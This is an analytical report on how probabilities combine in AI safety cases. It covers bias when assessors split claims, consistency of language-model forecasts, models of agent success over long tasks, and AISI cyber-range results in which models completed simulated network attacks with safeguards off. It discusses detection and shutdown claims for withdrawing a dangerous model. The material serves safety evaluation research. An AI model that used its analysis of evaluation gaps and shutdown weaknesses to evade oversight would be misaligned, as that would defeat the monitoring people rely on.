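Suppose an assessor believes that a claim is 90% likely, but every answer the assessor gives is a weighted average of belief (weight 0.9) and equal probabilities for the possible answers (weight 0.1). For a yes-or-no question about the whole claim, the equal probability is 50%, so the assessor answers 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%, or 86%. The table compares this answer with the results of two ways of splitting the claim. When the assessor splits it into conditions, the conditional beliefs are equal and multiply to 90%.

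| What the assessor answers | Confidence with five parts | Confidence with 14 parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One yes-or-no question about the whole claim | 86% | 86% |
| One question listing success and every cause of failure | 83% | 82% |
| A yes-or-no question about each condition, then multiplying | 70% | 44% |

However many causes are listed, this assessor's answer can't fall below 81%, because nine tenths of it still comes from the belief of 90%. When the assessor multiplies conditional probabilities, the answer can keep falling, because each new question adds another high probability that is pulled towards 50%. This would produce the reluctance to give high probabilities that Yudkowsky complained about. But the size of the pull in this example is invented, and the experiments on lists don't show how strong it would be over a chain of conditional questions.

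### Whether splitting makes estimates more accurate

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer derived their condition for random error mathematically, so it can't show whether people's estimates of the parts are accurate enough for splitting to help.

Most of the experimental evidence is about estimating quantities rather than probabilities. For example, people can estimate how many cups of coffee a country drinks in a year by multiplying its population by the average number of cups per person. In *Judgmental decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested this technique on ten problems with 280 people, who made 1,078 estimates. Splitting improved accuracy when the answer was a very large number that people were very unsure about. For other problems, it often made the estimates worse.

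If the same holds for probabilities, splitting should help more with a tiny chance of catastrophe, where a direct guess could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, than with a claim that is roughly 90% likely. The coloured-shapes data suggest the same, since multiplying was more accurate than the direct estimate for small shares and less accurate for the largest. Neither study involved rare catastrophes, so this is only a reason to treat the two kinds of claim differently until someone tests splitting on both.

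Recent work with AI forecasters suggests another way splitting may help. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a drug by the end of the year. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro read its results before forecasting the main question.

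The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the resamples.

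The gain came from better calibration. For example, events given a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that did not. The subquestions also brought extra research, most of it done two days later, so splitting may not explain the whole gain. Gemini 3 Pro could use or ignore the answers, and nobody multiplied them together, so the process resembled an assessor reading a list of side-claims and then judging the whole argument.

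Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested whether making related forecasts logically consistent improves them. For each question, a language model wrote other questions with a fixed logical relation to it, such as its opposite, a full set of alternatives, or stricter and looser versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning, and revise them together.

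On a test set of 1,587 questions, this improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Simpler methods of removing contradictions did less well.

| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Trained model that reads the forecasts and the reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% |
| Moving the numbers to a nearby consistent set | −2.8% |
| Trained model that reads the forecasts without the reasoning | −2.7% |
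| Untrained language model that reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction the researchers measured but made the forecasts less accurate. Most of the benefit came from examining the reasons behind conflicting numbers. This supports asking an assessor to explain a gap between a direct estimate and a product instead of adjusting one to fit the other. But the study covered opposites, alternatives and nested events, not chains of conditional claims.

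### Experts

Expertise reduces some of these biases but does not remove them. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared people who knew different amounts about a fault tree's subject. Those who knew more were more accurate when the tree left out causes, but they still did not fully account for the missing causes.

Doctors have shown a similar bias when making a diagnosis. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave physicians a description of a patient with abdominal pain. One group estimated the chances of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. A second group, whose list included three more diagnoses, gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

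Experiments on doctors diagnosing patients are probably a better guide to how safety assessors judge claims than experiments on students betting on marbles, because doctors and assessors both weigh incomplete evidence in a field they know. But none of these experiments tested people who assess safety cases. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities given to the lowest-level claims in a safety case often depend on subjective judgement that others cannot easily reproduce, and they call for more research on how to set them.

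Researchers could directly test how splitting a claim affects assessors' accuracy. They could train some models to have a dangerous ability that ordinary tests miss, then write an evaluation report for each of these models and for harmless ones. One group of assessors would use a report to estimate the probability of the top claim, a second group would estimate the probabilities of three subclaims, and a third would estimate those of 14 subclaims. The researchers would know which models were dangerous, so they could measure which group was most accurate.

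### Language models as assessors

Researchers have begun to use language models for some of this assessment. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores automatic review of assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases, and Barrett and colleagues used a panel of language models to estimate probabilities for a cyber safety case. Researchers can ask a model about the whole and the parts in separate conversations, so that one answer cannot influence another.

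In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' forecasts follow the chain rule of probability. They asked models for the probability of one event, of a second given the first, of a third given both, and of all three together. The product of the first three answers should equal the fourth. They counted an inconsistency as a failure if it was at least as serious as giving an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening.

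OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, often failed. The table shows its results on 200 sets of questions from forecasting websites and 300 sets based on news articles.

| Check | Failures, forecasting websites | Failures, news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two claims multiplied | 41% | 66% |
| Three claims multiplied | 30% | 54% |
| Joint probability within the Fréchet bounds | 24% | 23% |

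The last row shows that in about a quarter of cases, o1-mini's three answers were inconsistent no matter how the two events were related. The failure rates don't show whether the products were too high or too low, so they don't settle the dispute over splitting.

The models that were more consistent when multiplying the probabilities of two claims were also better forecasters. On the questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between inconsistency on this check and the Brier score was as high as 0.92. But when the researchers forced one model's answers to agree on some other checks, its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate, so the correlation may only reflect that better models are better at both consistency and forecasting.

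Newer models rarely make the most obvious mistake, which is to rate a combination of claims as more likely than one of its parts. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did this on a set of 50 English items, and the worst of five models did it 10% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models also did very well on sets of exclusive outcomes and on events that imply one another.

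Some of this success may come from familiarity with the famous examples. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev answered a standard Linda-type problem correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times.

Avoiding this mistake is also a very weak requirement. An assessor could assign 90% to each of five independent conditions and 89% to all five together without making it, although the correct joint figure is 59%. To calculate a joint probability accurately by multiplication, a model needs good conditional probabilities, and *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) found that language models consistently did worse with conditional distributions than with joint ones.

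AI models do not always share people's biases about lists. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested two models, Jev and Qwen3.8-27B (an open-weight language model), on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. When they asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities added up to 114% on average, as support theory would predict for people. Qwen's added up to only 71% when the researchers read them from the probability that its next word would be "yes". Both models gave "either X or Y" a probability about five or six points lower than "not Z", although the two mean the same thing here. Support theory predicts the opposite, because "either X or Y" names the possibilities. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) reports that grouping the answer options differently also changes the probabilities that image-interpreting models give.

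*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on questions much closer to an assessor's task. In one set, a claim was true only if all its subclaims were true, and the model had to judge it from the reports of sources whose reliability was uncertain. Potash asked for the probability of the whole claim, of one key subclaim, and of the whole claim both if that subclaim was true and if it was false. Because the claim cannot be true if the subclaim is false, its probability should equal the probability of the subclaim multiplied by the probability of the claim given the subclaim. In one example, the correct figures were 49% and 94%, which multiply to 46%.

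Across Potash's main tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the answers it gave in parts by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The gaps were largest for claims made up of subclaims when the evidence used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. Those gaps were equivalent to about four percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 at probabilities near 50%. Longer reasoning did not make the answers more consistent.

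On some of these claims, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to rate the whole claim higher than their ratings of the parts implied, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to rate it lower. A developer using a panel of models therefore could not correct for splitting by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Splitting did not generally make the models more accurate. Depending on the model, the answer built from parts was closer to the truth than the answer to the whole question in 39 to 49% of cases. These figures combine the two-link chains with questions where the model averaged over separate cases, such as a source being careful or careless, so they don't test multiplication alone. When the two answers were far apart, the one built from parts was closer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

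Direct answers far from the answer built from parts had between two and five times the average error of those close to it. A reviewer could therefore use the gap between the two answers to decide which claims to examine again, even without knowing which answer to believe.

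## AI success on single steps and on whole tasks

Developers can also multiply probabilities when they argue about what a model can do. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes the whole attack about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With 30 steps, the figure falls to about 0.1%, and a developer might conclude that the model can't carry out the attack. This argument splits the attack instead of the safety claim, so underestimating the model's success rate makes it look safer than it is. Researchers can test the argument by having a model attempt the same task many times.

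### Ord's half-life model

METR, a research organisation, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a human expert takes. It typically runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

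The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the fall. Perhaps an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the work, counted in human minutes. If T is its 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizons for any two success rates p and q have the ratio

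T_p / T_q = ln(p) / ln(q)

Under the formula, a model's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

Under this model, how finely a task is divided doesn't change the estimate for the whole task. An agent with a half-life of one hour has an 89% chance of completing each ten-minute part of an hour's work, and a 98.9% chance of completing each one-minute part. Multiplying the chances for all six ten-minute parts, or all 60 one-minute parts, gives 50%. If the model were right, a developer could measure success on short steps and multiply to find the chance of completing a long attack.

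### Long tasks go better than a half-life predicts

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026 because of a new analysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task. It can be written as

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans.

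The choice of curve has little effect on predicted success near the 50% horizon but a large effect for long tasks. The table shows what four curves predict for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a task that takes a human eight hours. All four predict a 50% chance of success on a task that takes a human 59 minutes.

| Curve | Chance of completing an eight-hour task |
| --- | --- |
| Constant failure rate | 0.4% |
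| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9% |
| METR's type of curve, matched to the 50% and 80% horizons | 11% |

In a safety argument, using the half-life would give a chance of success about 30 times lower than using METR's type of curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull and METR curves fit the data about equally well. Ord agreed in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the data cannot show which is right at the extremes.

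The apparent fall in the failure rate may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to the first paper. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the rest. It completes 55% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate across all tasks would imply that it completes 0.8% of eight-hour tasks, but it actually completes 12.5%, nearly all of them from the easier half.

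Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success rates at different task lengths cannot distinguish these explanations, however precisely METR measures the rates. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If the failure rate is constant within each task, and tasks of all lengths have the same mix of difficulty, succeeding at a task four times in a row is as likely as succeeding once at a task four times as long. Requiring four successes in a row should therefore shrink the 50% horizon by a factor of four. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon shrank by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, averaged over models.

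This points towards a failure rate that rises during a task, whereas Hamilton's curves suggested a falling rate. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model, and some evidence against it in the strongest models. But the evidence against it disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Difficulty might also grow faster than human time does, which would produce the same pattern.

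The evidence is clearer that success depends heavily on the particular task. Zhao reports that in 83% of cases a model's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. METR reports that on tasks that take a human 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with an average success rate of 50% can therefore do many of the tasks reliably.

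These figures describe older models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the 50% horizon had reached about 4.9 hours by November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so its curve does not reliably show how the newest models would do on work that takes a human several days.

### Errors that lead to more errors

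METR's tasks are not scored at every step, so they cannot show directly how one step affects the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler task to measure this effect. Models were given a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

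All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the length of the record mattered. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. Much larger models handled a long, correct record well, but earlier errors still made them less accurate.

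A developer who multiplies step scores can overstate or understate the chance of a perfect run. First-turn accuracy is too high for later turns, so using it for every turn makes the estimate too high. Multiplying the average accuracy at each later turn makes it too low, because those averages include runs that have already gone wrong.

For example, suppose a model gets a step right 98% of the time if it has made no mistakes so far, and 70% of the time if it has. Its chance of getting all ten steps right is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Its average accuracy falls from 98% at the first step to 93% at the tenth, because more runs contain an error by then. Multiplying the ten averages gives 64%, which is too low because the chain rule uses the accuracy at each step among runs with no earlier mistakes, and that is 98% every time.

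Earlier errors had no such effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. In the leading results from 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Today's leading models also reason before they act, so dependence on earlier errors may matter less for them, although adding numbers is much simpler than attacking a network.

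### Steps and completions in simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. Its newest results come from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models completed the attack in every finished run, without human help, although AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

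The table sets these results beside those from two earlier ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower.

| Range and date of report | Model | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
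| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results are strong evidence of what the model can do without safeguards on a network that nobody is defending in real time, but not of what an ordinary user could do to a real company.

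The older results from The Last Ones are more useful for comparing success on single steps with success on whole attacks. The range has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, or about 69%. A developer who treated that fraction as the chance of passing each step, and assumed the steps were independent, would put the chance of completing the whole attack at about six in a million, but the model completed it in three of ten runs.

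The calculation fails because a run that stalls never reaches the later steps, but the average counts those steps as failures. If the model completes the steps in order, its ten runs passed about 220 steps and stalled seven times. It therefore passed about 97% of the steps it reached (220/227), which implies a 37% chance of passing all 32, close to the observed 30%. Some agreement is expected because the calculation uses the number of stalls, but the result shows how much can depend on using conditional probabilities.

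The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, gives a 14% chance of completing the attack. The model never completed it in ten runs. With a 14% chance per run, ten failures in a row would happen about a fifth of the time, so the result is compatible both with equally difficult steps and with one step that the model could hardly ever pass.

AISI faced the same uncertainty in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that such a result does not show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or cannot sustain a long attack. The difference matters for safety because a person with the missing skill could help the model past a single hard step.

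Scores on separate tasks are also a poor guide to success on whole attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average scores on AISI's expert-level tasks of 71% for GPT-5.5, 69% for Mythos Preview and 52% for GPT-5.4. In their first tests on The Last Ones range, GPT-5.5 completed two runs out of ten and Mythos Preview three, while GPT-5.4 completed none. Both measures ranked GPT-5.4 last, but nobody could have predicted the other two models' completion rates of 20% and 30% from their task scores.

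A model can also fail a whole task because of steps other than the ones the task is meant to test. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment. About a month later, a newer version of the same model completed the simulation in three out of ten attempts.

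Success also depends on the computing budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six tasks that would take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 always succeeded at five of them under a tight limit on how much text it could process, and at all six without the limit. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that in July AISI advised people to take the budget into account whenever they interpret a model's cyber results.

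### Ten steps at 80%

The ten-step attack shows how much such details can change the answer. In every row below, the model's average success rate at a single step is 80%, with one try and no help.

| Situation | Chance that the attack succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt, independent steps at 80% each | 11% |
| Five independent attempts at the whole attack | 43% |
| One retry after a failure at any step | 66% |
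| One retry, but each failure has a 25% chance of ending the attack | 43% |
| A person completes one of the ten steps | 13% |
| Nine steps at 88% and one at 8% | 2.5% |
| The same, but a person completes the hardest step | 32% |
| Steps at 95% on half of all targets and 65% on the rest | 31% |

Retrying single steps helps most because the model keeps the progress it has already made. With one retry, its chance of passing each step rises from 80% to 96%, so its chance of passing all ten is 66% (0.96¹⁰). The next row is lower because a real network might have defenders who notice failed attempts. AISI's April and May tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so they were closer to the case in which the model can retry without consequences.

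Whole attempts can also be cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to complete Zero Energy, down from $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker who can pay for one attempt at that price can probably pay for five.

Human help makes little difference when all the steps are equally difficult, but it can make a large difference when one step is much harder than the others. In the example with one step at 8%, a person who completes that step makes the attack more than 12 times as likely to succeed. An end-to-end test without human help would show a success rate of 2.5%, which might make the model look nearly harmless.

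Variation between targets raises the average success rate from 11% to 31%, because the model completes 60% of attacks on the easier targets and only about 1% on the harder ones. An attacker who can recognise the easier targets has a 60% chance of success. Variation also makes retries less useful. Five independent attempts with a 31% chance each would have an 84% chance of at least one success, but five attempts on the same randomly chosen target would have only a 53% chance, because a first failure probably means the target is a harder one. METR's repeated runs of the same task mostly either all succeed or all fail, which suggests that real tasks vary in this way.

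### When step scores are enough

Step scores can support an inability claim if the attack requires a step that the model almost never completes, because the whole attack cannot succeed more often than that step. The developer still has to show that the attack has no other route, that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability, and that the attackers of concern could not do the step themselves or get help with it. The success rate also has to stay low when the model is allowed to retry. A step that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

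A long list of moderately difficult steps supports a safety claim much less than one very difficult step does. If an AI has an 80% chance of success at each of ten steps, the task may look as safe as a single step with an 11% chance, but retries can raise overall success to 66% for the ten steps and only 20% for the single step. The developer can use the product of the step success rates only after measuring each step from the state a successful attack would have reached, with the retries, tools and budget a real attacker would have. Even then, the developer should not let the average hide targets that are much easier than the rest.

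When the model can do most of the steps, only an end-to-end test can show whether it recovers from its mistakes, finds a route that the evaluators did not list, or loses track of a long plan. If it succeeds, that is direct evidence that it can do the whole task on networks like the one in the test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate there is at least 78% in the conditions AISI tested.

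Failures are harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 failed in all ten runs, but at the same confidence level its true success rate could be as high as 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 failures in a row and cost about $50,000, at $168 per run. Those runs would still cover only one network.

Evaluators could learn more from a failed run by restarting the model just after the step where it stalled. If the model then completes the rest of the attack, human help with that one step may be enough to make it dangerous. If it soon stalls again, the developer has better evidence that the model cannot carry out the attack and knows which further steps to test.

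## A trial on a cyber inability argument

Barrett and colleagues propagated probabilities through part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. They expanded the branch on novel attacks, where the developer relies on spotting new kinds of attack after release and withdrawing the model. They invented the details and probabilities, and did not claim that the argument was strong. Their trial shows how the combination rules behave on a realistic argument, but it is not evidence about the safety of any actual model.

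### A seven-day response

The claim in the trial is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Three subclaims divide up the seven days, and each has a side-claim about the quality of its evidence.

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
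| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 80% | 70% | 56% |

One more side-claim, at 80%, is that the three activities follow each other without delay. That makes seven components.

The evidence for the last subclaim in the table is a successful test of the emergency procedure. The side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. Barrett and colleagues doubt that it did, because managers under pressure to keep the model running might ignore the procedure. They also doubt the detection subclaim, because some past attacks went unnoticed for many weeks.

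The detection subclaim covers all novel attacks, so the 60% is the confidence that it holds for every one of them, not the share of attacks that monitoring catches. The subclaim would be false even if a developer had a good record of catching 95% of them within a day. Barrett and colleagues suggest that future work try putting a probability inside the claim, for example that the chance of losses above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage. Assessors could have more confidence in a claim like that because it is weaker.

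The subclaims are also stricter than the seven-day deadline requires. If detection took two days, the update took three and the shutdown took one, the developer would finish in six days even though the detection subclaim was false. Barrett and colleagues note that a quick update leaves more time for the shutdown, but both of their calculations treat every subclaim as necessary. The results therefore probably understate the chance of meeting the deadline.

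### Product and sum of doubts

The product method multiplies all seven numbers:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.174

Barrett and colleagues report this as 0.2 in one place and 0.17 in another.

The sum of doubts adds the doubts (one minus each confidence) to get an upper limit on the doubt in the whole claim:

0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5

Subtracting this from 1 gives a confidence of −0.5. A probability cannot be negative, so the researchers round it up to 0.

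Their explanation of this rule contains a mistake. They write that the doubt in the whole claim equals the sum of the separate doubts if the failures are independent, and is smaller otherwise. In fact the two are equal only if the failures are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can happen together. Suppose two subclaims each have a 10% chance of being false:

| How the failures are related | Chance that at least one subclaim is false |
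| --- | --- |
| They never happen together | 20% |
| They are independent | 19% |
| They always happen together | 10% |

The sum of doubts gives 20%, which is exact in the first row and too high in the others. It is never too low, because it is the lower Fréchet bound restated in terms of doubt. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only the product needs it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an early account of the approach they followed, requires independence only for the product. Bloomfield and Rushby later confirmed that the sum of doubts applies to correlated claims.

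The mistake does not affect the researchers' numbers, because they used the right formula, but it does affect how to interpret the zero. The seven doubts add up to 150%, so they cannot be mutually exclusive, and their sum cannot be the exact overall doubt. Zero is only the lowest confidence consistent with the seven numbers. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, confidence could be as high as 60%, the figure for the weakest component.

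### What 95% confidence would take

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how much confidence each of the seven components would need, if all were equal, for the whole claim to reach 95%. The product method requires 99.27% for each component, which is the seventh root of 0.95. The sum of doubts requires 99.29%, because it divides 5 percentage points of doubt equally among the seven components.

The same calculation for longer arguments gives the following.

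| Components | Needed for each (product) | Needed for each (sum of doubts) | Doubt allowed for each | Total if each is 99% (product) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 99.27% | 99.29% | 1 in 140 | 93% |
| 20 | 99.74% | 99.75% | 1 in 400 | 82% |
| 50 | 99.90% | 99.90% | 1 in 1,000 | 61% |

The two rules give nearly the same result here because small doubts rarely coincide, even when they are independent. Their results differed for the original fragment because its doubts were large.

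Barrett and colleagues expected 99.3% to be extremely difficult to reach for any component. They did not test this, but the shutdown subclaim suggests they were right. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea how often the developer would shut the model down in time, and learns only from drills. Under the uniform prior used earlier for Trump's six stages, the assessor would need 138 successful drills in a row to be 99.3% confident that the next shutdown would happen in time. The drills would also have to resemble a real emergency, and it is uncertain whether they would.

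If the components tend to fail together, their marginal probabilities can be lower than 99.3%, but their conditional probabilities must still average about 99.3%.

The researchers concluded that under these rules, confidence in a completed version of the cyber template could easily fall very low, even to zero. That would remove one of the benefits they had hoped for, which was that a developer could use the number to decide when it had done enough safety work.

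### The penalty for adding claims

The penalty on more thorough cases that Barrett and colleagues noticed applies under both rules. If a reviewer of the seven-day response points out that the developer must also be able to switch off every running copy of the model, and assigns that subclaim 90% confidence, the product falls from 17.4% to 15.7%. In a stronger case at 95%, the same addition would lower confidence to 85.5% when multiplying the subclaims and to 85% when summing the doubts.

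The penalty could grow as models improve. AISI expects more capable systems to need more complex arguments, so their safety cases would tend to score lower even if the developers did equally good work on every part.

The lower score is justified if the seven-day response always depended on reaching every copy. A reviewer comparing two developers can then add the missing claim to the shorter case. This removes the advantage of leaving it out without inflating the longer case's score.

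Some additions should raise confidence. Barrett and colleagues mention two sources that could reveal a new type of attack: automated analysis of criminal chat groups, and reports shared by companies' security teams. If each source alone justified 60% confidence in detection, and the two were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), and the total would rise from 17% to 24%. Under the rules, extra evidence like this lowers the total only if the assessor treats both sources as necessary.

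### The adjustment factor

Bloomfield and Rushby's method lets an assessor multiply the result by a factor, f. Barrett and colleagues say one purpose of this factor is to give credit to an argument that uses more steps, each smaller and better justified. They call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and worry that two assessments would be hard to compare if the assessors chose different factors. They suggest limiting the adjustments, following an explicit procedure, or at least writing down the reasons.

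These safeguards would make the factor f easier to check, but they don't explain why it should exist. If smaller steps are better justified, the assessor should already have given them higher probabilities, and f would count the same advantage twice. If the assessor was too cautious to do so, f might correct for that bias, but the right correction depends on the size of the bias, which nobody has measured.

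An assessor could also choose f to reach an answer that already seemed right, in which case the seven estimates would have no effect on the result. For example, someone who already thinks the developer has a 50% chance of keeping to seven days could set f to 2.9 to raise 17.4% to about 50%.

The factor can create a new dependence on how finely the argument is split. Assessors can apply it at every step, and the seven-day argument has four steps, one for each subclaim's evidence and one that combines the subclaims. A factor of 1.05 at each step raises the total from 17% to 21%. Over 50 steps, the same factor would multiply the result by 11.5, so a developer could raise the confidence just by adding steps.

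A factor f is better justified when it corrects for dependence. In the earlier example of careful and careless teams, the five conditions had a 77% chance of all being true, compared with 59% if they were independent, which gives a factor of 1.3. A reviewer can challenge the estimates behind that factor, such as the share of teams that are careful. Here f is only shorthand for the result of a proper conditional calculation. When f is used to reward thoroughness, it mostly undoes an unwanted result.

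For the seven-day response, a factor that adjusts for dependence could be at most about 3.4, because a larger one would raise the total above the weakest component's 60%.

### Regrouping the seven components

An assessor can also merge parts of the fragment. Merging each subclaim with the side-claim about its evidence leaves four components, at 48%, 81%, 56% and 80%, whose product is still 17.4%. Merging those four leaves a single component at 17.4%. The sum-of-doubts rule also gives −0.5 at every level, as long as the assessor uses it throughout.

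So regrouping the same numbers does not change the total, but making fresh estimates for the merged claims can. The table shows totals for the assessor described earlier, whose answers all lie a tenth of the way from true belief to 50%. It covers the original fragment and a stronger one in which each of the seven components warrants 99.27% confidence.

| Grouping | Original numbers regrouped | Fresh estimates, original fragment | Fresh estimates, stronger fragment |
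| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven components | 17% | 14% | 67% |
| Four components | 17% | 16% | 78% |
| One component | 17% | 21% | 91% |

The assessor's beliefs are the same in every row and imply totals of 17% and 95%. The number of questions affects the stronger fragment much more, because all its components are close to 100% and the pull lowers every answer.

Fresh estimates can also differ for better reasons. Multiplying separate estimates for the shutdown subclaim and its side-claim gives 56%, which leaves out the chance that the drill was unrealistic but the developer would act in time anyway. If the developer would do so in half the cases where the drill was unrealistic, an assessor asked directly about the shutdown should say 71% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5). This change alone raises the total for the seven-day response to 22%. But an assessor asked only about the seven-day limit might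 overlook the pressure to keep the model running and so give too high a number.

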